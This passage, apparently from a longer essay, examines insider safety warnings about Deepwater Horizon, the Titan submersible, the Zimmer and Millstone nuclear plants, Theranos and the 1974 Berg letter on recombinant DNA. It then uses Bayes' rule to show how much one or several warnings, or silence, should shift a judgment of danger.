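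One insider warned about a different BP platform in the Gulf, Atlantis. Kenneth Abbott, who had worked there for a contractor, said BP had issued final engineering drawings for only 274 of the platform's more than 7,100 pieces of equipment. In May 2010, a few weeks after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, he sued the federal regulator to make it shut Atlantis down. The regulator reported in 2011 that it had found problems with BP's record-keeping but no merit in the claim that crews lacked the critical drawings, and it let the platform keep operating. BP later won in court. If Atlantis had exploded instead of the Deepwater Horizon, Abbott would probably be as well known as Boisjoly.

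### Two near misses and a pressure test

In December 2009, a crew on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, tested a well and concluded that it was sealed. They then began replacing the heavy drilling mud in the pipe above with seawater, which is lighter and holds back less pressure. The seal failed, and mud and gas shot up onto the rig before the crew closed the well. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but the Deepwater Horizon's crew never received them. In March 2010, that crew had a near miss of their own at Macondo, when fluid entered the well and no one noticed for about half an hour.

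The earlier North Sea event closely resembled the disaster. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) devotes a chapter to why such lessons did not spread. Drilling involves an operator such as BP and a contractor such as Transocean, and the Board found obstacles to sharing lessons both between companies and around the world. In 2008, BP planned to specify whether it or its contractor was responsible for each major risk on its Gulf wells, but it did not follow through. Experiments suggest that even when people learn of a near miss, they often take the good outcome as reassurance.

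The last signal came on the day of the explosion, when the crew ran a negative pressure test to check that the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. They replaced some of the mud with seawater, released the pressure at the top, closed the valves and watched the gauges. The pressure stays at zero if the well is sealed and rises if oil or gas is pushing in from below.

They could read the pressure through two connected pipes, the drill pipe and a narrower one called the kill line, and the readings should have matched. The drill pipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch while the kill line showed zero. A blocked kill line could explain the difference. According to the Chemical Safety Board, a thick fluid the crew had pumped in to separate mud from seawater was lying across the blowout preventer and had probably plugged the line.

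The men on the rig settled on a harmless explanation for the pressure in the drill pipe, relied on the kill line, and declared at about 8 p.m. that the well had passed. The explosion came less than two hours later. The Board saw evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous information as support for what people already believe.

Transocean told every worker on the rig that they could halt a job they thought unsafe, and BP's representatives could have ordered more tests. But the crew saw the sign of danger and did not recognise it as one, which makes this a case of incubation in Turner's sense. A protected channel for complaints would have done little that evening because nobody had recognised a problem to report.

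### What the government did after the blowout

Officials opened inquiries at once. President Obama appointed a commission, and the Coast Guard shared the main technical investigation with the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) covers events on the rig, including the evacuation. The Minerals Management Service investigated the well, so it was examining an industry it had been responsible for policing.

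The highest level of response, an order to stop, came within six weeks. On 27 May the government announced a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling and halted work on 33 exploratory wells. On 22 June a federal judge blocked the moratorium, ruling that the Interior Department had not justified so broad a ban. The department issued a new order on 12 July and lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. The moratorium lasted about four and a half months, but the first permit for the kind of work it banned came only at the end of February 2011.

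The Interior Department also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had sold drilling leases and collected royalties while enforcing safety rules on the same companies. By October 2011 the department had split leasing, revenue and safety among three bodies.

Binding rules took longer. In October 2010 the department issued emergency rules on well design and required companies to run safety management programmes. Its main rule on well control and blowout preventers followed in April 2016, six years after the explosion. The Trump administration loosened parts of that rule in May 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in August 2023. In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board found that American rules still required little attention to human factors, meaning how people read instruments, communicate and make mistakes.

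Congress did the least. In July 2010 the House passed a broad bill on offshore drilling and a separate one to protect offshore workers who reported dangers, but the Senate passed neither. Congress also did not raise the $75 million limit on a company's liability for spill damages, which did not cover cleanup costs. In 2012 it did pass a law that sent most of the fines from the spill to the Gulf states.

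The workers' complaints seem to have played only a small part in the official response, although the disaster is often described as full of ignored warnings. The Interior Department ordered the break-up of the regulator on 19 May and the moratorium on 27 May. The New York Times first reported the survey on 21 July, so the survey can't have prompted or strengthened either decision. It may have helped the whistleblower bill, which the House passed nine days later, but the bill never became law.

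### Lochridge's report on the Titan

The Titan's hull was a carbon fibre cylinder about eight feet long and five inches thick, with a titanium dome at each end. OceanGate intended to take paying passengers in it to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,880 metres down, where the water pressure is more than 5,500 pounds per square inch. Carbon fibre consists of thin layers held together by resin. Where the resin does not bond properly, the layers can separate (delamination), which weakens the hull. No recognised standard existed for a submersible hull made this way.

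David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, inspected the hull and gave his findings to the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and other directors in January 2018. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), he reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in the ends cut from the cylinder. He also listed pitting, excess glue and other defects. He later told an investigator that the offcuts were "like Swiss cheese".

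Rush called a meeting on 19 January and recorded it. He acknowledged hiring Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, then said Lochridge's idea of the right way to do things was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". *OceanGate Titan*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reprints the exchange from the Coast Guard's report. Lochridge said OceanGate dismissed him that day, while the National Transportation Safety Board dates the dismissal to 23 January.

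Rush understood the warning and knew who was giving it. Choo would presumably call his response risk denial. Challenger's engineers faced managers who argued about data, whereas Rush objected to outside checking itself and thought the bodies that certify submersibles slowed innovation. Another employee, a technician with Coast Guard experience, told him that the company could not avoid the rules on passengers by calling them "mission specialists". Rush replied that he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard became a problem.

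Several OceanGate staff who worked on the final expedition, however, told the National Transportation Safety Board that safety was a priority and that managers encouraged them to speak up. Their examples mostly concerned the small boats that carried people to and from the launch platform. A company can be careful about boat safety and still refuse to discuss the hull of its submersible.

### What became of the complaint

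On 6 February 2018 Lochridge wrote to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, and attached his inspection report. In emails that OSHA later gave to investigators, he described one danger in terms that a non-engineer could understand. The manufacturer had certified the submersible's window for 1,000 metres, which an official could have confirmed by telephone, and OceanGate planned to take the vessel to 4,000 metres with passengers who did not know about the limit.

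OSHA handled the letter as a complaint about Lochridge's dismissal under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids employers to punish seamen for reporting safety problems. An investigator first asked whether Lochridge counted as a seaman. On 26 February the agency opened a case to decide whether OceanGate had retaliated against him. If he had won, OSHA could have ordered the company to compensate him or take him back, but it could not have used this law to keep the Titan out of the water.

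Lochridge continued to give OSHA information. He said that OceanGate's head of human resources had resigned over the same concerns and was willing to talk, and that three well-known industry experts would support him. OSHA's first formal letter to him went to an old address and was returned. Meanwhile, OceanGate sued him and his wife for damages, according to a March 2018 summons in OSHA's case file. Lochridge told the BBC in *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower* that the company asked him to drop his OSHA complaint and pay $10,000 in legal costs. He eventually withdrew the complaint.

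The Marine Technology Society, a professional body, also wrote to OceanGate. The exhibit list on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page gives the letter's date as 27 March 2018. According to Aerossurance, the letter contrasted OceanGate's approach with the standards that the rest of the industry followed and warned that the result could be "catastrophic". It went to the one person who had already heard and rejected that argument. The signatories were experts without access to the company's files, and Lochridge said that his three supporters had not seen his report. Because their warning was independent of his, it was stronger evidence about OceanGate's methods, but it could add nothing about the flaws he had found.

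The most important unresolved question is whether the Coast Guard knew about Lochridge's complaint. Unlike OSHA, it regulates vessels and can keep an unsafe one in port. The OSHA investigator told the National Transportation Safety Board that he could not recall any contact with the Coast Guard about the case, and the local Coast Guard officer in charge of inspections could not recall any either. But on 7 March 2018 OSHA had written to Lochridge: "The US Coast Guard has also been notified of your complaint." An email of 26 February, to a recipient whose name investigators redacted, encloses a copy of the complaint "for your information". An email written at the time is better evidence than a recollection five years later, so OSHA probably did send a notice. It may have reached an office that never passed it to the inspectors, or someone who took it for a labour dispute.

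### The implosion and the findings

Lochridge inspected the Titan's first hull, which OceanGate condemned around 2019. The company built a second hull in 2020, which imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the Titanic, killing Rush and the four others on board. Lochridge's warning was therefore less exact than it appears in many retellings. The window he worried about was apparently not the cause, since investigators traced the implosion to the carbon fibre.

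He was right, however, about how the company built and tested its hulls, and its methods had not changed. Investigators who examined offcuts from the second hull found porosity between the layers, gaps in the glue, and wrinkles that workers had ground flat. OceanGate had taken this hull on only 11 test dives, none below 170 metres, before carrying passengers to the Titanic in it. If an official had required independent certification in 2018, both hulls would have needed it, whereas an order to repair the first one might have changed nothing.

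A later warning concerned the hull that eventually imploded. On 15 July 2022, as the Titan neared the surface at the end of its eightieth dive, passengers heard a loud bang. The National Transportation Safety Board plotted the hull's strain readings against depth and found that its behaviour had changed from the next dive onwards. OceanGate had the same data but plotted them against time, and missed the change. When a contractor raised the passengers' concerns about the bang, among other problems, a director told her that she lacked "an explorer mindset". The company sent her home before her contract ended.

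The Coast Guard's board of investigation published its findings in August 2025. It mainly blamed the submersible's design, certification, maintenance and inspection, but also cited an "ineffective whistleblower process" (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). According to Hawkinson's *Titan sub disaster report latest*, the board also cited the "absence of a timely Occupational Safety and Health Administration investigation" and poor coordination between OSHA and the Coast Guard. Investigators noted as mitigating factors that OSHA had a heavy caseload and the Coast Guard had little experience with submersibles.

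Lochridge testified that a prompt investigation might have saved the five people aboard, as Fortune (2024) reported. The board thought that proper follow-up might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic dives, according to The Maritime Executive. Both judgements came after the deaths and are hard to test. The Coast Guard's interest could have forced a small, indebted company to explain in 2018 why it had no certificate. But Rush ran his dives from Canada into international waters, and the authorities there did not stop him. Canada's safety board found that the transport department knew the Titan was operating from St. John's and provided no oversight, as Smellie (2026) reported in *Titan tragedy report says Ottawa must oversee risky uncertified vessels*. A complaint that reached the right official in Seattle would have made the disaster less likely, but we can only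 guess by how much.

So far, officials have done little beyond investigating and making recommendations. The Coast Guard's board made 17 recommendations, including a new agreement with OSHA on whistleblowers, and sent them to the head of the service for a decision. The National Transportation Safety Board made four more, and the Canadian board asked for closer monitoring of uncertified vessels, but neither can issue rules. Lochridge's case did lead directly to one change after the implosion, when OSHA and the Coast Guard set up joint training and procedures for complaints under the Seaman's Protection Act. His warning added force to that change, since without his file investigators would have had no failed complaint to examine.

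### The cases compared

| | Challenger | Deepwater Horizon | Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How specific the warning was** | A seal, a minimum temperature and a particular launch | General complaints about maintenance and reprisals; a pressure reading that the crew misread | Defects in the first hull; a window certified for a quarter of the depth |
| **Who received it** | Thiokol's executives and NASA's booster managers | Consultants working for Transocean; BP's executives, about other sites | Rush, then OSHA, and probably someone at the Coast Guard |
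| **Whether the receiver could stop the activity** | Yes | The crew and both companies could; the consultants could not | Rush could; OSHA could not under the law it applied; the Coast Guard could within its jurisdiction |
| **What the disaster added** | Proof and attention | Attention, and the will to use existing powers | Proof and attention, with little new legal power so far |

Lochridge's warning was more specific than those of the rig's anonymous workers, but it had no more effect on the dives than theirs had on the drilling. He put it in writing, attached evidence and sent it to a government agency, all of which whistleblowers are often advised to do. His precision mattered afterwards, when investigators could trace how the complaint was handled and identify where it stalled. They could not trace the rig workers' warnings in the same way, because those were made in confidence to a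 consultant.

The powers of whoever received the warning explain more. At Thiokol and OceanGate, the warning reached someone who could stop the activity but had strong reasons to continue. When Lochridge went outside the company, the agency that listened had a duty to him as an employee but none to the passengers. Even when such a channel works, it can protect the person who gives a warning and leave the danger unchanged.

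The Interior Department had the legal power to suspend drilling before April 2010, but it lacked a reason that would hold up against the industry's objections. Even after eleven people had died, and with oil still flowing, a judge found its first attempt at a suspension too broad. A regulator who had tried the same thing in March, based on a confidential survey that rated the rig fairly well, would almost certainly have lost. After the Titan imploded, OceanGate suspended its own operations, so no regulator had to order it to stop.

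## Warnings that stopped something without a disaster

David Lochridge's complaint about the Titan reached a federal agency, but the submersible kept diving until it killed five people. Other insiders have had more success. Accident inquiries leave such cases out, but court papers, regulators' orders and press reports document four of them fairly well. Regulators stopped work on a nearly finished nuclear plant in Ohio, kept one in Connecticut from restarting, and took action against the blood-testing company Theranos. Biologists stopped some of their own experiments. Newspapers, rising costs and routine inspections also played a part in some of these cases, so the insiders' warnings were not necessarily what stopped the work.

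### The Zimmer plant

The Cincinnati Gas & Electric Company began building the William H. Zimmer nuclear plant beside the Ohio River in 1972. In 1979 it hired a private detective, Thomas Applegate, to look into doctored time cards. He concluded that faulty construction was a greater danger to the plant. According to Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant*, the utility ignored his allegations and fired him in 1980. He took them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants. The NRC investigated and found no problems.

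Applegate then turned to the Government Accountability Project, a group in Washington that helps whistleblowers. One of its lawyers, Thomas Devine, spoke to witnesses who told him they wanted to be at least 100 miles away when the plant started up. In December 1980 the group complained to another federal agency that the NRC's investigation had been inadequate. The NRC's internal auditors reviewed that investigation, and the NRC began a second one early in 1981.

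This time the NRC talked to people who had worked on the site. Its *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982) attributes the allegations to present and former employees and the Government Accountability Project. Investigators found that the company had violated 12 of the 18 criteria in the federal rules on quality assurance. These rules matter because government inspectors can't watch every weld and depend on the builder's records of who made it, what metal went into it and whether it passed inspection. In November 1981 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for an inadequate quality programme, false documents and harassment of its own quality inspectors.

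The company had meanwhile agreed to check the work it had already done. By the end of September 1982 it had found about 4,200 departures from requirements and had decided what to do about 800 of them. On some welds, workers had left ripples in the metal that could hide flaws on an X-ray. About 70 per cent of the welds in the structural steel needed reworking, and crews had started on them before the reviews were finished, so they risked welding over bad metal. On 12 November the NRC's five commissioners voted three to two to suspend all safety-related construction immediately. Time reported that the agency had never before done this at a plant so close to completion.

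The company had hired Applegate, a detective, to look into something else, and he was there only briefly. He still counts as an insider under the definition used here because his job gave him access that the plant's neighbours lacked. The site workers are clearer examples, since they had seen the work being done. The Government Accountability Project, an outside organisation, passed on their claims and pressed the agency to examine them.

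The insiders and their lawyer clearly triggered the second investigation, since the NRC had already looked at the plant and found nothing. Their part in the stop order was less direct. By November 1982 the NRC also had the results of its own later inspections, and a national body of boiler inspectors, called in by the state of Ohio that March, was reporting similar faults. But the checks that followed the 1981 investigation had revealed most of the known defects. The boiler inspectors might eventually have found the problems, but without the insiders the NRC would probably not have stopped construction when it did. Even with their warnings, it took about two years.

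Costs did more to end Zimmer as a nuclear plant. In 1969 the owners expected to pay $240 million. In the autumn of 1983 the engineering company Bechtel estimated that finishing the plant properly would bring the total to $3.1 billion, and a credit agency downgraded all three owners the day after Cincinnati Gas & Electric's president tried to calm investors. On 21 January 1984 the owners announced that they would try to convert the plant to burn coal, as Cincinnati Gas & Electric's *Motion for Withdrawal of Application* records. Time listed three other nuclear plants whose owners still meant to open them, although their estimated costs had risen between five and ten times. Zimmer's had risen thirteenfold, presumably in part because doubtful work had to be checked and redone, so the warnings contributed to the increase but were not the only reason for it.

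Nobody can say whether Zimmer would have had an accident. Two commissioners dissented from the order. Thomas Roberts argued that most of the findings concerned paperwork and procedures, and that the company had offered two days earlier to do nearly everything the order required. John Ahearne agreed with the order's substance but opposed making it effective immediately.

### Millstone's fuel pool

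Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, especially in the first few days. When operators refuelled Unit 1 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, they moved all 580 fuel assemblies into a cooling pool authorised to take only a third of them. George Galatis, a senior engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, realised that the cooling system was not designed for so much heat. If it failed at the wrong moment, the water could boil and release radioactive steam.

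In June 1992 Galatis wrote a memo saying the pool violated the plant's licence. The company did nothing with it for three months, according to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, and outside consultants later agreed with him. An executive told the magazine that these were "legitimate professional differences of opinion". He said the pool had never boiled and that staff would have had plenty of time to respond to any problem. He also pointed to a 1977 NRC statement that appeared to let the company unload the whole core for operational reasons.

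Galatis eventually went to the NRC and found that its officials had known about the practice since at least 1987. On 21 August 1995 he and a small non-profit, We the People, petitioned the agency to suspend Unit 1's licence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* noted that he may have been the first utility employee to ask the government to close a plant he helped to oversee. That October he found in the operators' logs that crews had moved fuel as soon as 65 hours after shutdown, a quarter of the required time.

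The NRC's investigation soon went beyond the pool. Its inspector general, who examines the agency's own conduct, opened an inquiry at the same time. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant*, the petition led to a series of inquiries that uncovered safety problems at many other plants. In January 1996 the NRC had Millstone's reactors on a watch list of plants that could operate but needed more attention. Time put Galatis on its cover in March. In June the NRC moved the reactors to a stricter category, which included no other plant in the country and required them to stay shut until the owner could show substantial improvement. Unit 1 never ran again, and the owner closed it permanently in July 1998.

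The cover story can't have caused the investigation, because the petition, the inspector general's inquiry and the January listing all came before it. The story may have made a difference in June, since the agency had tolerated the practice for at least eight years and public embarrassment could well have made it stricter. But the agency also now knew about weaknesses across the whole site, which it would have had to deal with anyway. Galatis triggered the investigation and was one of several causes of the long shutdown.

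Others at Millstone had raised safety concerns before him. Time reported that two dozen employees had claimed in recent years that the company fired or demoted them for doing so, and that the NRC had fined the company in two of those cases. As with OSHA and the Titan, punishing retaliation was separate from fixing the problem the employee had reported.

### Theranos

Theranos, a California company, claimed it could run accurate blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Erika Cheung worked in its laboratory from October 2013 to April 2014, testing patients' samples on the company's own machine, the Edison. Laboratories check such a machine by running samples whose correct results they already know. If the machine's results are too far off, they should not use it on patients until they have fixed it. Cheung testified that the Edison failed these checks at alarming rates, according to *United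 States' Opposition to Appellant's Motion for Release Pending Appeal* (Hinds, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023). Another scientist, Surekha Gangakhedkar, had resigned in September 2013 because the company was about to use unreliable machines on real patients.

Cheung's colleague Tyler Shultz emailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, on 11 April 2014, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016). Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial* reports that Cheung took her concerns to managers, a senior executive and a board member, who all rebuffed her. In 2015 she wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories.

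CMS inspectors arrived unannounced that autumn and finished their on-site work on 20 November. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". It proposed sanctions in March and imposed them on 7 July. It revoked the California laboratory's certificate and fined the company $10,000 a day until it corrected the problems, according to The National Law Review. By then Theranos had stopped using the Edison on patients and voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results the device had produced in 2014 and 2015. In a later settlement, CMS agreed not to revoke the company's certificates and cut the fine to $30,000, and Theranos agreed not to run a laboratory for two years, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*.

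Cheung was one reason for the inspection, but the laboratory was also due for a routine visit. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016) calls the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey" and does not name whoever complained. Inspectors would probably have come without Cheung, but a complaint can help them decide where to look. In 2015 CMS faulted the laboratory for having had no quality control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, a period that covers all of Cheung's time there. Holmes conceded at her trial that the inspection report vindicated the quality control concerns that Cheung and Shultz had raised.

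The Wall Street Journal started publishing its investigation of Theranos in October 2015, while the inspection was under way or about to begin, and the attention may have made CMS more thorough. But it can't explain all the official interest, because inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration had already spent ten days at the company in late August and early September, according to Dark Daily. The newspaper's reporter, John Carreyrou, said he could not have broken the story without three insiders: Cheung, Shultz and a former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, Dark Daily reported. The same people informed both the newspaper and the regulator, so there is little point in dividing the credit between the press and the insiders.

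Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no findings on several allegations in the press, including one that the company had cheated on proficiency tests. Patients were also harmed. One received a false positive result for HIV and another an incorrect result about her pregnancy, according to the appeal court's opinion upholding the fraud convictions of Holmes and her deputy, *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025). But Cheung based her warning on failed checks in the laboratory, and CMS acted without waiting for a publicised death or injury.

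### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, where it would multiply. At Stanford, the biochemist Paul Berg and his student Janet Mertz were planning to do this with DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals. From the summer of 1971 other scientists objected that the altered bacteria might be dangerous. By 1974 improved techniques let researchers clone DNA from almost any organism, and the concern had spread beyond the Stanford experiment.

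Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Three months later, he and ten others, including James Watson, published a letter in Science. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One type would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, and the other used DNA from animal tumour viruses, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

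The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, with some lawyers and reporters present. They drew up safety guidelines that allowed research to resume after a pause of about seven months. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued its own guidelines in 1976.

This is the clearest of the four cases of a warning having force by itself, because no accident had happened and no regulator or newspaper had forced the scientists to act. It is also the least like the others, because Galatis and Cheung had to convince someone who could overrule them, whereas Berg and his co-signers were leaders of the field. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique. They were asking their peers to accept a short delay to a small part of their work. AI companies also need nobody's permission to delay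 their own models, but they have investors and competitors to think about.

The letter also had weaker evidence than the other warnings. Its signers could explain how an altered bacterium might cause harm but had no example of one that had. Some critics later called the process too alarmist, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. Distillations reports that when an interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he had made the right decision, he said it had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it again. The feared epidemic never came, which could mean that the precautions worked or that there had been little to fear.

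### What the cases have in common

| | First warning inside the organisation | Warning to an outside body | Official or voluntary stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zimmer** | 1979–80 | 1980 | November 1982 |
| **Millstone** | June 1992 | Petition in August 1995 | June 1996, when the NRC barred a restart |
| **Theranos** | By April 2014 | 2015 | July 2016 |
| **Berg letter** | 1971, about one experiment | July 1974, to all scientists in the field | July 1974 |

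In the three cases with a regulator, the insider pointed to something an official could look up. At Zimmer it was the welding records, at Millstone the licence and the operators' logs, and at Theranos the results of the quality checks. An inspector could see from a log that Millstone had moved the fuel too early, without having to trust Galatis's judgement about the pool.

Each company had also broken an existing rule, which put the burden of proof on the company. At Thiokol, Robert Lund had found himself trying to prove that Challenger's booster would fail. The NRC stopped construction at Zimmer because it lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company was building the plant according to its permit, and it did not have to prove that the plant would fail. Similarly, when Theranos wrote that it expected several of the faults to have no effect on patients, CMS rejected these answers because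 the company had not shown how it reached them. An insider who can show that a company has broken such a rule has a much easier task than one who must show that an accident is coming.

The NRC and CMS also had the authority to stop operations, which OSHA did not have over the Titan. The biologists had no rule to cite and no regulator to enforce one, but they could stop the work themselves.

These conditions made success possible but did not guarantee it. At Millstone, the practice was on record and the NRC knew about it. The agency could have acted at any time after 1987, but nothing happened until Galatis petitioned. At Zimmer, the NRC's first investigation missed defects that its second found throughout the plant. In both cases someone outside the ordinary chain of inspection, a lawyer or an inspector general, had to make the agency look again. An insider who writes one letter and waits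 may get no further than Applegate did in 1980.

Geddes's caution about choosing cases by their outcome applies here too. These four are well known because the work stopped. Other insiders may have had equally good evidence, a broken rule to point to and a capable regulator, and still failed to stop anything. If no accident followed, hardly anyone would have heard of them. Kenneth Abbott's claim about BP's Atlantis platform, for example, was also checkable, but the platform kept operating. The four cases show that a warning can trigger action without a disaster, but not how often this happens.

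### Was Three Mile Island the real cause?

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, the year before Applegate went to the NRC. A sceptic could argue that the NRC listened to later whistleblowers because the accident had frightened the public and discredited the agency, putting it under pressure to avoid another failure. If so, the warnings about Zimmer and Millstone also gained force only after a disaster, though it happened at a different plant.

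Some evidence supports this. Zimmer was further along in construction than any plant the NRC had stopped before, which is what one would expect if the agency had recently become stricter. The accident may also have helped end the project by making lenders more nervous about nuclear power.

But the NRC did not seem to have become eager to hear from insiders. When it first looked into Applegate's claims, after the accident, it found nothing. Time reported that Devine later used a lawsuit to show that an NRC official had told investigators to withhold, and even destroy, documents about problems at Zimmer. On 30 July 1982 the commissioners ordered the agency's licensing board to dismiss eight complaints from a local group, the Miami Valley Power Project, about quality assurance and the company's competence. Fifteen weeks later they stopped construction because of failures in quality assurance.

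Officials knew about the fuel pool at Millstone for at least eight years, all of them after Three Mile Island, and did nothing. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued from the NRC's own data that oversight had not improved as the agency claimed, and that some high-priority safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. These findings fit what happened to Galatis, but the group campaigns against lax regulators, and its evidence, unresolved technical issues, is at best an indirect measure of how an agency treats whistleblowers.

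The NRC already had the power to stop Zimmer before the accident. Its order relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and Roberts's dissent cited rulings from 1973 and 1977 on when the regulator could take emergency action.

A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Three Mile Island may have made it more damaging for officials to be caught ignoring a warning, even if it did little to make them welcome one. That would explain why the NRC turned insiders away when they came alone but acted once a lawyer, an inspector general or a magazine was involved. Two plants are too few to test this idea. It would help to know how the agency handled similar allegations before 1979.

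Asilomar is the simplest counterexample, since no accident with recombinant DNA had come before it. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the biologists did not have to persuade a reluctant authority. Theranos is closer to what the sceptic has in mind, because a federal agency acted against a company that denied the problem, even though no recent laboratory disaster had prompted it to act.

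Earlier harm played a part even in that case. In 1988, Congress passed the law that CMS later enforced, after newspapers reported that careless laboratories were missing cancers in cervical smears. It seems reasonable to say that past harm produced the rule and the agency, and that Cheung's complaint then helped prompt the agency to enforce the rule without a new disaster. If harm from 27 years earlier disqualified a case, hardly any action by a safety regulator could count as a response to a warning alone, because so many safety laws began with people getting hurt. Someone who warns about a technology that has no such rule or agency must first persuade lawmakers to create them, or persuade the people doing the work to stop.

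## How people judge a warning before and after the outcome

When Erika Cheung complained about Theranos, inspectors could compare her claims with the laboratory's own quality checks. Many warnings come with much less evidence to check. A manager may have to halt a project on the word of an engineer who could be mistaken and whose last two warnings perhaps came to nothing. An investigator who reads the same engineer's memo after an explosion can judge it far more easily, because the outcome is known.

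### What one warning is worth

As an invented example, suppose a company has 1,000 projects to approve, and 20 of them contain a fault that will cause a disaster unless someone repairs it. Its engineers warn about 80 per cent of the faulty projects and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The managers will receive 16 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so a manager who hears a warning and knows nothing else should put the probability of real danger at 16 in 114, or about 14 per cent.

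Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add more evidence:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before it × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

The odds before the warning are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The warning multiplies them by 80 ÷ 10 = 8, which makes them 8 to 49.

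The probability that a warning is right depends heavily on how common real danger is. If one project in a thousand were faulty, the same warning would leave the probability of a fault below 1 per cent, but if one in ten were faulty, it would raise the probability to 47 per cent. Two managers can therefore agree about how reliable an engineer is and still disagree about whether to believe her. With a mature technology, they can look up how often similar projects have failed, but with a new one they have to guess.

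A warning that is probably false can still be a good reason to stop. If a warning has a 14 per cent chance of being right, a delay is worthwhile when the disaster would do more than about seven times as much harm as the delay. Statisticians later estimated a similar risk for Challenger's launch, which could have waited for warmer weather. Frequent false alarms explain why a manager might doubt a warning, but they justify going ahead only if stopping is expensive compared with the possible harm.

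### Several warnings, and silence

How much a second warning adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. If two engineers have separate evidence and make their mistakes independently, both will raise a false alarm on only 1 per cent of sound projects, and each warning multiplies the odds by eight. If both have read the same faulty gauge, they will make the same mistake, and the second warning adds nothing.

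| Warnings received | Separate evidence | Mostly shared evidence | One measurement, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| **Two** | 57% | 20% | 14% |
| **Three** | 91% | 27% | 14% |

The middle column assumes that after one engineer warns, each colleague who has seen most of the same data joins her 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 60 per cent of the time if it isn't. Each extra warning then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only 1.5.

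The seal engineers at Thiokol worked largely from the same photographs and bench tests, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent engineers would have been. The Marine Technology Society's letter to OceanGate added more to David Lochridge's warning, because it was independent of his report. Colleagues who share one set of data can still check whether the first engineer misread it, but they can't correct an error in the data.

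Silence is also evidence about whether a danger is real. Suppose three engineers with separate evidence could have warned and only one did. The two silences would bring the probability of danger down to 0.8 per cent, which is lower than before anyone spoke. However, this assumes that the other two would have spoken freely. If fear of reprisals silences half of the people who would otherwise warn, whether or not the danger is real, a single warning is as strong evidence as before, but silence is much weaker evidence of safety. One warning and two silences then leave the probability at 6 per cent, three times its starting value. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon told consultants that they feared reprisals, so managers in Houston had little reason to be reassured by hearing few complaints.

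### Why complaint statistics don't settle it

This calculation requires the share of dangerous projects that drew a warning and the share of safe projects that did. Both figures are hard to find because organisations usually record only how many complaints they received and what proportion they confirmed.

NAVEX, an American company that runs hotlines for employers, has reported for years that a typical client substantiates a little over 40 per cent of the reports it investigates. That suggests internal complaints are right far more often than the 14 per cent in the example, but most of them concern personnel matters. An employee who reports a manager's harassment is usually describing something that has already happened, which an investigator can confirm by talking to witnesses, whereas an engineer who warns that a tank will burst is predicting something that hasn't happened yet.

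A substantiation rate also depends on how thoroughly the investigator looks. Anyone counting complaints after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first investigation at Zimmer would have recorded Thomas Applegate's as unfounded. Even a confirmed complaint, such as the one about record-keeping on BP's Atlantis platform, may not mean a disaster was coming.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to danger for another reason. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used NAVEX's records and found that companies whose staff used internal reporting more later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The most likely explanation is that people report more where they expect managers to act, although well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer legal problems. Either way, an official who treated every busy hotline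 as a sign of trouble would often inspect the wrong companies.

### How an outcome changes the reading of a file

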